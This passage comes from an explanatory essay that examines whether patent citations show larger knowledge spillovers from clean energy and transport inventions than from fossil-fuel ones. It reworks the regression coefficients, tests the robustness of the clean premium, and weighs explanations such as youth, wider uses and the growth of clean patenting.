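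The number of citations therefore depends partly on where inventors file their patents. Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors compare inventions first filed at the same office in the same year, which removes some of this effect. But the later patents that cite these inventions can come from any office. If inventors in one field file more of their later patents in the United States, the field could receive more citations without producing larger knowledge spillovers.

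### Citations by the same inventor or company

The main counts exclude an inventor's citations to her own earlier patents, because these don't show her learning from anyone else. The counts do include citations between colleagues, so if one Toyota engineer builds on another's work, the citation counts even though Toyota both paid for the research and benefits from it.

To deal with this, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also removed citations between patents filed by the same company or person. The gap fell from 0.430 to 0.363. Nearly all of the fall was in electricity, from 0.488 to 0.350, while transport stayed at about 0.35. The sample also shrank from 1,149,988 inventions to 421,872, which may explain some of the fall.

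The lower figure is a better measure of spillovers, but it still isn't exact. Companies with different names can belong to the same owner, and a company may have paid for a licence to use the patent it cites. In that case the inventor has received some of the value, so the citation overstates the spillover.

### Citations added by examiners

Examiners add citations to show how a new invention relates to earlier ones, whether or not the inventor had heard of them. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, found that examiners had added 63% of the citations on the average American patent, and all of the citations on 40% of patents. Alcácer and Gittelman warn that studies which mix examiners' and inventors' citations may reach conclusions about what inventors know that are biased or look more certain than they are.

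Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty surveyed inventors in 2000 and found that they were fully aware of fewer than a third of the citations on their own patents. But *Revealing the spatial extent of patent citations in the UK* (Wilkinson and Arcaute, 2023) cites the survey, along with European work by Duguet and MacGarvie (2005), as evidence that some knowledge does pass between the inventors of citing and cited patents.

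For a comparison between two fields, it matters whether examiners treat both fields alike. Suppose that three later inventors learn from a clean invention and cite it, while two learn from a dirty invention and cite that. The clean invention has 50% more citations. If examiners then add two citations to each, the totals are five and four, and the gap shrinks to 25%. But if examiners add four to the clean invention and two to the dirty one, the totals are seven and four, and the gap grows to 75%. (All these numbers are invented.)

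There is evidence that examiners and inventors choose different citations. *Does it matter where patent citations come from?*, a study of European patents, found that the distance between the inventors, the difference between their technologies, the passage of time and legal strategy all affected citations. Some of these factors could differ between clean and dirty technologies, so examiners' additions may not cancel out in a comparison of the two.

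The obvious remedy is to count only the citations that applicants made. When Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors did this, the gap rose from 0.430 to 0.624. We would expect this rise if examiners had added citations to both groups fairly evenly, as in the first version of the example.

The 0.624 needs some caution, though, because the 2017 paper is an unfinished draft. It describes the results of this test as barely changed, which doesn't match the figures. That wording may be left over from the 2013 study, since the same passage mentions a result for a fuel sector, which was part of that study but not of this comparison. The test should also have used fewer inventions, because only some patent offices record who added each citation, but the draft reports the full sample.

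The result also looks quite different on PatentRank, a score that ranks a patent higher when highly ranked patents with short reference lists cite it. Without examiners' citations, the clean advantage on this score falls from 0.292 to 0.041, and in transport it is too small to distinguish from zero. The drop may have little to do with clean technology in particular, because the advantage of granted patents over other applications also falls, from 0.491 to 0.102. Removing so many citations seems to shrink the differences between all patents.

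Dropping examiners' citations can also remove real evidence of learning. An inventor who copied an idea may leave out the source on purpose, and an examiner who adds it is recording a real spillover. Some of the remaining citations are also misleading, because an inventor may first read a patent after finishing her own invention, when her lawyer is preparing the application.

### Citing for legal advantage

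Applicants have reasons to cite more or fewer inventions than they learned from. A long list of references makes a patent harder to overturn in court, because it is difficult to argue that an earlier invention invalidates the patent if the patent office has already considered that invention and rejected the argument. Many companies employ former examiners as patent attorneys, who know what the office will look for. But each extra citation may narrow what the applicant can claim as new.

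Citations to very similar inventions are the most likely to be about legal boundaries. One remedy is to count only citations from patents in a different technology class, where the two inventions are less likely to overlap. When Dechezleprêtre and his co-authors did this, clean inventions still led dirty ones, but by 0.247, compared with 0.457 for citations within the same class.

This test excludes everything one battery maker learns from another, which can be a great deal. It also fails to exclude loosely related patents from other fields that an attorney cites to be safe.

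Long citation lists became more of a problem over time. In *Patent Citations Reexamined*, Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020) used the text of American patents to measure how similar each patent was to those it cited. They found that the average similarity had fallen considerably and that a small minority of patents made a large majority of all citations. An economist who counts every citation equally may therefore be measuring the habits of a few applicants. PatentRank reduces this problem by dividing a patent's influence among everything it cites.

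Text similarity can also mismeasure spillovers. Two teams that have never heard of each other may solve the same problem in the same way and describe it in similar words. An engineer who borrows an idea from a distant field, as with the X-ray machine and the hybrid car, may write a patent that uses very different words from its source.

### Knowledge that never enters a patent

The remedies so far deal only with citations that shouldn't count. They don't help with knowledge that spreads without a citation, such as unwritten skills or inventions that companies keep secret.

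Roach and Cohen, in *Lens or Prism?* (2013), matched companies' patents to a survey of their research laboratories to test how much patent citations miss of what companies learn from public research, such as university research. Citations reflected knowledge that researchers had written down, but missed much of what passed through private contacts and contracts. References to journals and conferences tracked learning from public research better than references to other patents did.

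That could affect a comparison of clean and dirty patents, because some energy technologies depend on science much more than others. Hötte and her co-authors linked American patents to the scientific papers they cite. In recent years, between 35% and 65% of the citations in patents on solar panels, nuclear fusion and biofuels went to scientific papers. For wind, hydropower, geothermal power and nuclear fission, the share was below 10%.

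If a solar researcher publishes a discovery and also patents it, later inventors may cite the paper and not the patent. A count of patent citations would miss some of the benefit, and would probably miss more for solar panels than for wind turbines. Counting citations to papers as well would help, and patents can now be matched to the papers they cite fairly reliably. About 99% of the matches that Hötte and her co-authors used are correct, and they cover about 93% of the references they should. But citations to papers also miss secrets and unwritten skills, and much of the science that patents cite comes from public laboratories, so it isn't a spillover from private research.

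### Testing citations against geography

Another way to test whether citations reflect learning is to look at where inventors live. If inventors learn more easily from people they can meet, they should cite nearby inventions more often than they would by chance. But inventors in the same industry tend to live near each other, which could also explain why they cite their neighbours, so the test needs a control group.

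Wilkinson and Arcaute applied this test to British patents. For each patent that cited a British invention, they randomly picked a control patent from the same year and technology class that didn't cite the invention. About 2.8% of the citing patents came from the same local area as the invention, compared with 0.4% of the controls. The citing patents were also closer than the controls to the invention in their detailed technology codes, but the effect of location remained after the researchers allowed for that.

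Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2018), in *Reversed citations and the localization of knowledge spillovers*, question what this kind of result means. They studied citations that are unlikely to reflect any learning from the cited invention. If these also cluster near the invention, clustering can't be good evidence that the other citations reflect learning. They conclude that inventors may well learn from their neighbours, but that patent citations are unlikely to capture this learning.

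Their finding is about geography and doesn't show that the gap between clean and dirty inventions is false, but the same method could help check that gap. An economist could collect citations that can't reflect learning and see whether clean inventions receive more of those too. If they did, part of the clean advantage would have to come from something other than learning, such as the way lawyers and examiners search for earlier patents.

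## Comparing citations to clean and dirty patents

Clean inventions in the sample receive 3.40 citations on average, 48% more than the 2.30 for dirty ones. This raw gap is a poor measure of spillovers because clean and dirty inventions also differ in age, filing location and sector, all of which affect citations.

Clean inventions are newer, so later inventors have had less time to cite them, which makes the clean advantage look smaller than it is. Other differences make it look larger. Inventors now patent and cite far more than they used to, so a recent invention collects citations faster than an old one did. Transport inventions, both clean and dirty, also receive more citations than electricity inventions, and 42% of the clean inventions are in transport, compared with 35% of the dirty ones.

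Counting only the citations from an invention's first five years gives every invention the same amount of time to be cited. The averages are then 1.81 for clean inventions and 1.07 for dirty ones, so clean inventions receive about 70% more citations. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues give the figure as 74%, but 0.74 is the absolute difference between the two averages.

The citation gap between clean and dirty inventions is larger over five years than over their lifetimes, but the five-year gap isn't more accurate. Counting each invention's citations over its first five years corrects for newer inventions having had less time to be cited, but clean inventions still benefit from tending to come from years when inventors were citing more.

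This can badly distort an average. Suppose dirty inventions from 1970 receive 1 citation each and clean ones 1.5, while dirty inventions from 2000 receive 4 and clean ones 6. Clean inventions receive 50% more citations in both years. But if 90% of the dirty inventions date from 1970 and 90% of the clean ones from 2000, the overall averages are 1.3 for dirty inventions and 5.55 for clean ones, so clean inventions seem to receive more than four times as many citations.

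### The regression

To compare similar inventions, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues use a Poisson regression, a standard method for explaining counts. In simplified form:

**expected citations = exp(β × clean + controls)**

The variable "clean" is 1 for a clean invention and 0 for a dirty one, and exp(x) is about 2.718 raised to the power x. Being clean therefore multiplies the expected number of citations by exp(β). The purpose of the regression is to estimate β.

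The Poisson method can handle the 56% of inventions that have no citations. Comparing the average logarithm of each invention's citations would be simpler, but zero has no logarithm.

In its strict form, the Poisson model also assumes that the variance of the counts, a measure of how widely they spread, equals their average. But dirty inventions average 2.3 citations with a variance of about 35, because a few inventions receive hundreds. The researchers therefore estimate the model by pseudo-maximum likelihood, which works even when the variance and the average differ. They also tried another count model, the negative binomial, with simpler controls and found very similar results.

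The most important controls are the fixed effects, which give each combination of patent office, year and sector its own baseline. The regression therefore compares inventions only with others in the same group. For example, a hybrid drive that a carmaker first filed in Japan in 1998 is compared with petrol-engine inventions from the same office and year. In the made-up example, this would recover the true lead of 50%.

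The regression also controls for the month and for four features of the invention:

- **Earlier patents in the same narrow technology class.** Inventions in crowded classes receive slightly fewer citations. This control also picks up some of the difference between new fields and old ones.
- **Family size**, the number of countries where the inventor sought a patent. Filing abroad costs money, so a large family suggests that the owner expected the invention to be valuable. Each additional country goes with about 8% more citations.
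- **Whether the family is triadic**, meaning that it includes filings in the United States, Europe and Japan. Triadic inventions receive about 58% more citations than others of the same family size.
- **Whether a patent office granted the patent.** Granted patents receive more than two and a half times as many citations as other applications.

The last three controls are rough measures of quality, so the regression compares citations to clean and dirty inventions of similar importance. If clean research produced better inventions, these controls would remove part of its advantage, so they probably make the estimate more conservative.

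### What a coefficient of 0.430 means

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues read the coefficients as percentages, so their main result, a β of 0.430 for both sectors together, becomes 43% more citations. This approximation is accurate only for small coefficients, such as 0.05, where exp(0.05) is 1.051, or 5.1% more. Since exp(0.430) is 1.54, clean inventions receive about 54% more citations than similar dirty ones, or roughly 1.2 more than the average dirty invention's 2.3.

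Correcting the arithmetic makes the finding stronger. The correction also applies to the comparisons with grey technologies, where the coefficient of 0.502 for clean versus other dirty inventions means that clean inventions receive about 65% more citations.

The table converts the main coefficient and several variations on it.

| Inventions compared | Number of inventions | Coefficient | Extra citations for clean inventions |
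|---|---|---|---|
| Both sectors | 1,149,988 | 0.430 | 54% |
| Transport | 419,959 | 0.347 | 41% |
| Electricity | 748,918 | 0.488 | 63% |
| Both sectors, first five years' citations only | 1,162,220 | 0.382 | 47% |
| Inventions with at least one citation | 514,865 | 0.321 | 38% |
| Triadic families | 45,129 | 0.387 | 47% |
| First filed in the United States | 134,664 | 0.429 | 54% |
| First filed at the European Patent Office | 10,248 | 0.491 | 63% |

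Adding the controls raises the raw lifetime gap from 48% to 54% but lowers the five-year gap from 70% to 47%. About a third of the raw five-year gap therefore came from differences in when, where and in what sector inventors were working, or from the quality of their inventions.

The gap is smaller, at 38%, among inventions with at least one citation. So clean inventions are more likely to be cited at all, and they also get more citations when they are cited. The gap is largest among the most highly cited inventions. It also grew steadily over the five decades of the sample, so the 54% figure averages smaller gaps in the early years and larger ones later.

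The sample includes over a million inventions, so chance is not a serious worry. The standard error of the main coefficient is 0.014, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 50% to 58%. A much bigger source of doubt, which this interval doesn't account for, is whether citations measure learning equally well in both groups.

### PatentRank

A citation count gives a citation from an obscure patent the same weight as one from a patent that founded an industry. It could also favour clean inventions if inventors in clean fields habitually list more references.

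PatentRank adapts the method that Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. The score of patent *i* is:

**r(i) = α ÷ N + (1 − α) × the sum of r(j) ÷ B(j) over all patents j that cite i**

*N* is the total number of patents, and *B(j)* is the number of earlier patents that *j* cites. Each citing patent divides its score equally among the patents it cites. The first term gives every patent a small minimum score, and α sets the share of the total score distributed this way.

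Suppose there are 100 patents, so that the average score is 0.01, and α is 0.15. One later patent, with a score of 0.01, cites patent A and nothing else. Three later patents, each also with a score of 0.01, cite patent B among ten references apiece. The scores are:

- A: 0.15 ÷ 100 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0100
- B: 0.15 ÷ 100 + 0.85 × 3 × 0.001 = 0.0041

A has a third as many citations as B but more than twice the score.

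Each patent's score depends on the scores of the patents that cite it, which depend on the scores of the patents that cite them. So a computer starts with provisional scores and applies the formula repeatedly until they stop changing. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues use 50 rounds, though they say that a few are enough.

PatentRank gives credit for indirect learning. In the chain from the hybrid car to the X-ray machine, a citation count credits the hybrid patent only with Ford's citation. PatentRank also gives it some of the credit that Ford's patent earned from General Electric's citation.

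On this measure, the clean coefficient is 0.219 in transport and 0.333 in electricity, compared with 0.347 and 0.488 for citations. For both sectors together it is 0.292. Clean inventions still score higher than dirty ones, so longer reference lists in clean fields don't seem to explain the whole gap.

The citation count and the PatentRank index have different units, so comparing their coefficients doesn't show that clean spillovers are a third smaller than the citation count indicates. Before running the regression, the researchers sort all inventions by PatentRank and use each one's position in the list. A coefficient of 0.292 means that the average position of clean inventions is about 34% higher. An invention whose score is ten times its neighbour's might still be only one place above it, so the index doesn't show how large the differences are among the most influential inventions.

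PatentRank is also the less robust measure, because its clean advantage nearly disappears without examiners' citations.

### Could the inventors or their networks explain the gap?

People who work on clean technology may differ from other inventors. They might be better known, or belong to a small community whose members cite each other out of courtesy. To test this, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked at 41,713 inventors who had worked on both kinds of technology, about 3% of the inventors in their data. They gave each inventor a separate baseline, so the regression compares a person's clean inventions with the same person's dirty ones.

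These inventors' clean patents receive 32% more citations than their dirty ones without the individual baselines (a coefficient of 0.274) and 40% more with them (0.336). So the gap isn't explained by better inventors choosing clean technology. If anything, the inventors who did more clean work otherwise attracted fewer citations per patent.

The same test for applicants, who are mostly companies, lowers the coefficient slightly, from 0.400 to 0.380. A company's clean patents receive about 46% more citations than its own dirty ones, so the gap doesn't depend on which companies do clean research.

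These tests are less convincing on the worry about courtesy. They hold the cited inventor constant, but other people write the citations. Suppose battery engineers cite each other generously and engine designers don't. An inventor who moves from engines to batteries will then receive more citations, even if her work is no more useful than before. Individual baselines would count the increase as a clean advantage.

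Counting citations from other technology classes is a better test, since outsiders have less reason to follow the field's customs. Clean patents get 28% more of these citations than dirty ones (a coefficient of 0.247), and the PatentRank version gives nearly the same coefficient, 0.248. The clean advantage is still clear, but about half as large as in the main result.

The 0.247 may be wrong. The 2017 draft gives the same figure for citations from other countries, with the same coefficients on all four control variables. Two different counts would hardly ever produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error.

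The error is probably in the results for countries. When citations are split into two groups, the gap for all citations should normally fall between the gaps for the two groups. This holds for technology classes, where 0.430 is between 0.457 within the class and 0.247 outside it. But for countries, 0.430 is above both the 0.423 for citations from the inventor's own country and the 0.247 for citations from abroad.

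If so, the true gap for foreign citations is probably at least as large as the one for domestic citations. The PatentRank estimate is also larger for foreign citations (0.361) than for domestic ones (0.285). Another explanation of the gap is that clean inventors live closer together and learn from each other more easily. But if that were the main reason, the clean advantage should be concentrated in domestic citations.

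### Could public money explain it?

Governments have spent more on clean research than on dirty research. Between 2000 and 2012, OECD countries spent about 25 billion euros on clean energy research and 18 billion on dirty energy research. For cars, they spent 327 million and 198 million. If publicly funded research spreads more easily, for example because its results are open to everyone, the funding could explain the clean advantage.

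Dechezleprêtre and colleagues had public spending data for 28 countries from 1974 onwards. Among the inventions these data cover, the clean coefficient is 0.493 without a control for public spending and 0.507 with it. The control raises the coefficient slightly, whereas it would lower it if public funding explained why clean patents receive more citations.

The test provides much more evidence about electricity than about transport. It includes nearly 489,000 electricity inventions but fewer than 17,000 transport inventions, about 4% of the transport inventions in the full sample. For the transport inventions in the test, the clean coefficient is 0.253 with or without the control.

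The clean advantage is similar whoever applied for the patent, so it is unlikely to come from universities doing more of the clean research. The coefficient is 0.396 for universities, 0.418 for companies and 0.459 for private individuals. University patents do attract more citations than company patents, and academics may be readier to acknowledge other people's work. But universities account for only about 4% of the inventions in this test, which is too few to drive the overall result.

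The researchers tried several other controls, including the number of inventors on a patent, the number of technology classes it belongs to and the number of citations it makes. The clean coefficient stayed between 0.40 and 0.43 in each case.

### The missing test

None of these checks takes account of how many later inventors there are to do the citing. Suppose that 100 battery patents and 100 carburettor patents appear in the same year. Over the next decade, inventors file 300 more battery patents and 100 more carburettor patents, and each of these cites one of the originals in its own field. The battery patents end up with an average of three citations and the carburettor patents with one, although each later inventor learned the same amount. (These numbers are invented.)

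It is reasonable to call this a larger spillover, because the early battery patents helped three times as many people. But the cause of the extra citations matters for policy. If battery research boomed because of subsidies or a carbon tax, the extra citations are partly a result of those policies. A government that supported some other clean technology wouldn't necessarily see the same effect if few people went on to develop it.

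The regression controls for the number of earlier patents in a class but not later ones. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues evidently meant to test this, because the 2017 draft has a table for results that control for both, with headings but no numbers. An appendix contains unexplained graphs of the PatentRank gap labelled "future patents" and "no future patents".

Controlling for later patents would remove the effect of a field's growth, but it would also remove part of the spillover, because a useful invention can cause that growth. The true figure for learning would then probably lie between the estimates with and without the control. Only the estimate without the control is currently available.

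### An unfinished paper

In the 2013 working paper version of the study, which also covered fuel and lighting, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reported gaps of 23% to 160% for individual technologies. If the highest figure is also a coefficient read as a percentage, the clean inventions in that comparison received about five times as many citations as the dirty ones. A gap that large may come from a field with very few dirty inventions, such as lighting.

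For the 2014 version, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues kept only energy production and transport, and the average gap was still 43%. The October 2017 version covers the same two fields and adds evidence from companies' stock market values. Its summary gives the clean advantage as "up to 40%", although its main coefficient is higher.

In the 2017 version, the table that should contain the basic results is empty, and the text describing it gives the advantage as "XX to XX %". Several headings have nothing under them. The coefficients quoted here come from tables that are filled in.

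The 2014 paper by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues doesn't appear to have a journal version. In August 2025, the online catalogue EconPapers listed 96 citations to it, but the only related versions listed were other working papers. The 2013 version had at least one internal referee before release. A journal would normally have sent the paper to outside referees, who might have noticed the 74% that should be 70% and the repeated 0.247. The main coefficient has stayed at about 0.43 in every version, but the same team produced them all from similar data, so this is weaker support than a separate study would provide.

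### Other studies of energy research

Several other economists have measured spillovers from energy research, but most made different comparisons. *Where does energy R&D come from?* (Popp and Newell, 2012) used American patents to compare alternative energy inventions with other inventions by the same companies. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' summary of the results, the alternative energy patents received more citations, and from a wider range of technologies.

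This comparison resembles the test that gives each applicant its own baseline, and both find a gap in the same direction. But the other inventions could be anything the companies patented. If a company makes solar cells and televisions, this method compares solar cells with televisions rather than with coal plants.

*Spillover from private energy research* (Bjørner and Mackenhauer, 2013) found that private energy research may have smaller spillovers than other private research. This doesn't necessarily contradict the clean advantage, because the paper didn't separate clean energy from dirty energy, and most energy inventions are dirty. In the sample of clean and dirty patents, only 15% are clean.

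All three findings can be true together. To use invented figures, suppose that a dollar of research creates a spillover of 12 cents if it is clean, 8 cents if it is dirty and 10 cents if it is unrelated to energy. If 15% of energy research is clean, the average spillover from energy research is 8.6 cents. Energy research then creates smaller spillovers than other research, as Bjørner and Mackenhauer found, while clean energy research creates larger ones. This pattern fits another result in the 2017 draft, that dirty inventions receive fewer citations than the average invention and clean ones receive more.

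The difference affects what a government should expect from a subsidy. If money for solar research comes out of coal research, the clean-dirty gap is relevant. If a company funds solar research by cutting its research on televisions, Popp and Newell's comparison is more useful. A general subsidy for energy research, with no preference for clean technology, is closer to what Bjørner and Mackenhauer studied.

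Barbieri, Marzucchi and Rizzo (2020) compared green technologies with non-green ones in *Knowledge sources and impacts on subsequent inventions*. This is closer to a comparison of clean and dirty, but "non-green" is a wider category than "dirty" because it includes inventions unrelated to fossil fuels, such as a new zip fastener. Their results therefore can't directly confirm or refute the 54% figure.

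More recent work examines which technologies build on knowledge from which others, rather than comparing totals. In *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, Donald (2023) built a model of economic growth with clean and dirty technologies and used patent data to set the strength of the spillovers between them. He applied it to transport and electricity generation in the United States. In the model, the speed of a switch to clean technology depends partly on how easily producers can substitute one technology for another and partly on the network of spillovers.

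The model shows why the destination of a spillover matters, though it isn't an independent test of whether clean inventions have larger spillovers. In the citation counts, a petrol-engine patent that cites a hybrid-car patent adds to the clean total, just as an electric-car patent citing it would. Both are cases of learning and may raise productivity, but the first helps to improve petrol engines, which could slow the switch to electric cars. A table in the 2017 draft has a column for citations between clean and dirty technologies, but the column contains no numbers.

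## Whether clean technologies spill over more because they are clean or because they are new

Clean technologies are mostly younger than the fossil technologies they replace. The clean citation premium, the extra citations that clean inventions receive after controls, may therefore have little to do with the inventions being clean. If electric cars produce large spillovers because they are new, the premium should fade as they become ordinary, and a government could get the same benefit from funding some other new technology.

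There are three main explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Why clean inventions would receive more citations | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wider uses | Inventors in many industries can use them | Their citations come from a wider range of fields |
| Youth | Early ideas in a field make more later work possible | Other young technologies do as well, and the premium fades with age |
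| Growth | More later patents exist to cite them | The premium rises and falls with the pace of new patenting |

The explanations overlap, since a young technology with many uses is likely to grow fast. In the 2013 version of their study, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attributed the larger spillovers from clean technologies to both wider uses and youth. By 2017 they singled out youth, although their published results don't separate its effect from that of growth.

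### Wider uses

To measure how widely inventors use an invention, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues look at which technology classes its citations come from:

**generality = 1 − sum of (share of citations from each class)²**

If an invention receives four citations, all from one class, its generality is 1 − 1² = 0. If two come from each of two classes, it is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If each comes from a different class, it is 0.75. Originality uses the same formula for the citations an invention makes, and is high when the inventor drew on many fields.

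In transport, clean inventions score 0.047 higher than dirty ones on generality and 0.049 higher on originality. In electricity, they score 0.034 lower on generality and 0.054 lower on originality. If clean inventions produced more spillovers because they had wider uses, the clean premium should be large in transport and small or negative in electricity. But the estimated premium is larger in electricity, and about equal in the two sectors once grey inventions are left out.

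Generality also fails to explain differences between other technologies. Clean inventions are less general than biotechnology inventions, yet they receive about 50% more citations.

Controlling for generality directly, in a sample of 281,978 inventions, lowers the clean coefficient from 0.365 to 0.332. Clean inventions then receive 39% more citations than dirty ones instead of 44%. Even this small fall may exaggerate the role of wider uses, because inventions with more citations tend to score higher on generality, whatever the reason they are cited. An invention with one citation always scores 0, and one with two citations can't score above 0.5.

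Clean inventions also receive more citations from outside their own technology class. This is consistent with the result for electricity because generality depends on shares of citations rather than counts. Clean inventions have a larger lead in citations within their class than outside it, so they can receive more outside citations even if those make up a smaller share of their total.

The dirty electricity group includes furnaces and heat exchangers, which many industries use. Solar panels might look more general next to coal plants alone, which is one reason not to dismiss wider uses altogether.

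Buzzacchi, Croce and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge spillovers from green technologies*, studied 3.8 million applications to the European Patent Office, of which 8.3% were green, and found that knowledge from green inventions reached a broader range of sectors. But they compared green inventions with all others, not just with fossil ones, and green inventions could easily have wider uses than the average invention without having wider uses than fossil inventions.

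Even if clean inventions do have wider uses, that alone may not justify larger subsidies for green research. Karydas (2017), in *The inter-temporal dimension to knowledge spillovers*, reaches this conclusion using a theoretical model of economic growth with several sectors, where companies do their own research and also learn from each other. The conclusion follows once the model allows for the time an innovation takes to spread. It differs from economists' general advice to give more support to research whose results fit the practices of the wider economy.

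A simple calculation shows why delay can matter so much. Suppose one invention brings $100 of benefits to many industries after 20 years, and another brings $60 to a single industry after three years. At a discount rate of 5%, the first benefit is worth about $38 today and the second about $52. (The numbers are invented and don't come from Karydas's model.)

In the patent data, some of the clean advantage appears to arrive late. Clean inventions receive 47% more citations than dirty ones in their first five years and 54% more over their whole lives, so the gap must be larger in later years. Citation counts weight a citation after 20 years the same as one after two, so they slightly overstate the present value of the clean advantage.

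### Youth

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues measure a field's age from the first patent in its narrow technology code. Inventions in older fields receive fewer citations, but age explains little of the clean lead. With their most flexible control for age, a separate baseline for each percentile, the clean coefficient falls only from 0.410 to 0.354, which reduces the lead from 51% to 42%. With PatentRank, the coefficient falls by a similar proportion, from 0.283 to 0.247.

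The draft doesn't explain why the starting figure is 0.410 rather than the main estimate of 0.430. Age accounts for about a seventh of the coefficient when measured from 0.410, and a little more when measured from 0.430.

The date of a technology's first patent is only a rough guide to its maturity. Hötte and colleagues found that American low-carbon energy patents were mostly for hydropower and wind in the 19th and early 20th centuries, then for nuclear fission after the Second World War, and more recently for solar panels and wind again. A wind turbine patent from 1990 could therefore belong to an older field than a patent on electronic fuel injection, even if turbine makers had more left to discover. Controlling for a rough measure of youth removes only part of youth's effect, so the remaining 42% may still be partly due to youth.

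Another way to test the explanation is to compare clean inventions with other new technologies:

| Clean inventions compared with | Citation coefficient | Citations to clean inventions | PatentRank coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | −0.337 | 29% fewer | −0.249 |
| 3D television | −0.278 | 24% fewer | −0.120 |
| Information technology (IT) | −0.153 | 14% fewer | −0.039 (not significant) |
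| Robots | −0.127 | 12% fewer | −0.096 |
| Carbon capture (clean electricity only) | −0.083 | 8% fewer | 0.045 (not significant) |
| Biotechnology | 0.408 | 50% more | 0.131 |

Clean inventions receive fewer citations than inventions in most other new technologies, and their citation counts are much closer to IT's than to those of the dirty technologies they replace. This is what we would expect if clean technologies spill over more because they are new.

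Biotechnology is the exception. It is also a new field, but its patents receive far fewer citations than clean ones. One reason may be that later inventors cite biotechnologists' scientific papers instead of their patents. The biotechnology group also excludes medical preparations, which are one of the field's main uses. Still, the result suggests that being new doesn't guarantee a field many patent citations.

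The most direct test compares clean technologies with carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of power stations and factories so that it can be stored. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues chose carbon capture because it is new but tied to fossil fuels. Clean electricity inventions receive 8% fewer citations than carbon capture inventions, but 63% more than dirty electricity inventions in general. The researchers conclude that being clean is not the reason clean technologies have larger spillovers.

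Judging from the sample sizes, the data include only about 3,000 carbon capture inventions. That is still enough to rule out a large citation lead for clean inventions, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 2% fewer citations.

A bigger problem is that carbon capture is an odd example of a dirty technology, since its purpose is to cut emissions. If climate policy draws inventors to solar panels, it may draw them to carbon capture too. The test therefore shows that a technology can depend on fossil fuels and still attract many citations, but it doesn't separate the effect of being new from the effect of public interest in climate change.

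There is also some evidence that newness isn't the whole explanation. Clean inventions receive 25% more citations than other inventions within IT, and 84% more within biotechnology. Each comparison is between inventions in the same new field, so the field's newness can't explain the difference.

The IT comparison seems to be between clean IT inventions and all other IT inventions, although the draft describes these comparisons as clean versus dirty. The IT sample has 1.27 million inventions, nearly as many as the whole IT group. A clean IT invention also belongs to a second field, such as electric cars, and inventors in both fields may cite it. Elsewhere in the draft, each extra technology class is associated with about 11% more citations, which could explain part of the clean lead within IT.

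Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report no clean advantage within nanotechnology and robots, but their estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Clean inventions receive an estimated 37% more citations in nanotechnology and 97% more in robots, but both margins of error include zero. The nanotechnology sample has only 1,481 inventions, including those that are not clean.

An invention can also be new however old its field is, for example because it combines ideas that nobody had combined before. Buzzacchi and colleagues cite work by Popp and Newell (2012) and by Barbieri and co-authors (2020) that links the influence of green inventions to how novel and complex they are. If this kind of novelty is the main reason for the premium, an old field could keep the premium as long as its inventors kept finding new combinations.

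### Growth

As in the example of batteries and carburettors, a growing field can collect extra citations even if each later inventor learns the same amount. Those extra citations disappear once the growth stops. Suppose that every patent cites two patents from its own field, both from the decade before, and that all inventions are equally useful. The number of clean patents doubles each decade until it levels off, while the number of dirty patents stays the same (all figures are invented):

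| Decade | Clean patents | Citations each receives | Dirty patents | Citations each receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 4 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Second | 200 | 4 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Third | 400 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Fourth | 400 | – | 1,000 | – |

In the second decade, 200 clean patents make 400 citations, which are shared among the 100 clean patents from the first decade. Each receives four, twice as many as a dirty patent. In general:

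**citations received = citations made per patent × (later patents ÷ earlier patents)**

The premium disappears for patents from the third decade because the field has stopped growing. If only 200 clean patents had appeared in the fourth decade, each third-decade patent would have received one citation, half as many as a dirty patent.

To remove this effect, an economist needs to control for both the number of later patents and the number of earlier patents that compete for their citations. In the example, a first-decade clean patent receives 4 citations from 200 later patents, and a dirty one receives 2 from 1,000. Controlling for later patents alone would therefore make clean patents seem ten times as influential. Dividing citations by the ratio of later to earlier patents correctly gives 2 for both.

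The main regression controls only for earlier patents. The other checks don't solve the problem either:

- Comparing inventions from the same office, year and sector doesn't help, because clean and dirty inventions from 1990 can still have had very different numbers of successors.
- Counting only the first five years of citations leaves in whatever growth happened during those years.
- PatentRank corrects for long reference lists but not for a large number of citing patents. In the example, a first-decade clean patent would still collect twice as much credit from later patents as a dirty one.

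Counting only citations from other technology classes removes part of the effect, because an invention then gains nothing from growth in its own class. Clean inventions still receive 28% more of these citations than dirty ones. But several clean classes may grow at the same time. For example, fuel cells and electric propulsion belong to different classes, so a boom in electric cars could still bring extra citations to fuel cell patents.

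Growth in clean patenting is likely to increase citations to clean inventions more than to dirty ones, because clean inventors seldom cite fossil technology directly. Buzzacchi and colleagues report a finding by Jee and Srivastav (2024) that fewer than a tenth of green technologies in American patent data directly cite non-green ones. Most green technologies are linked to non-green ones only through other patents.

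Growth could also explain why the 2013 version of Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' paper found that inventions citing clean patents themselves receive about 34% more citations than inventions citing dirty ones. If the citing inventions are in the same growing field, they too have more later inventions to cite them, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that clean ideas are more influential.

The share of the premium that comes from growth is unknown, because the tables meant to control for growth have no numbers. This also makes it hard to predict what a subsidy would do. *Knowledge spillovers from clean innovation. A tradeoff between growth and climate?* (Martin and Verhoeven, 2023) estimates that supporting clean research brings global returns one-eighth higher than an untargeted policy. *Discussion of "Knowledge Spillovers from Clean Innovation"* (Dechezleprêtre, 2023), a set of slides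 responding to that paper, points out that a subsidy would itself produce more clean patents that can cite and be cited, so the spillovers would change with the policy.

### Whether the premium will last

If clean technologies spill over more because they are new, their spillover premium should shrink as solar panels, batteries and electric cars mature. If the premium comes from rapid growth in clean patenting, it should shrink when that growth slows, even if the technologies are still young. We would have much reason to expect the premium to last only if the cause is that clean technologies have wider uses.

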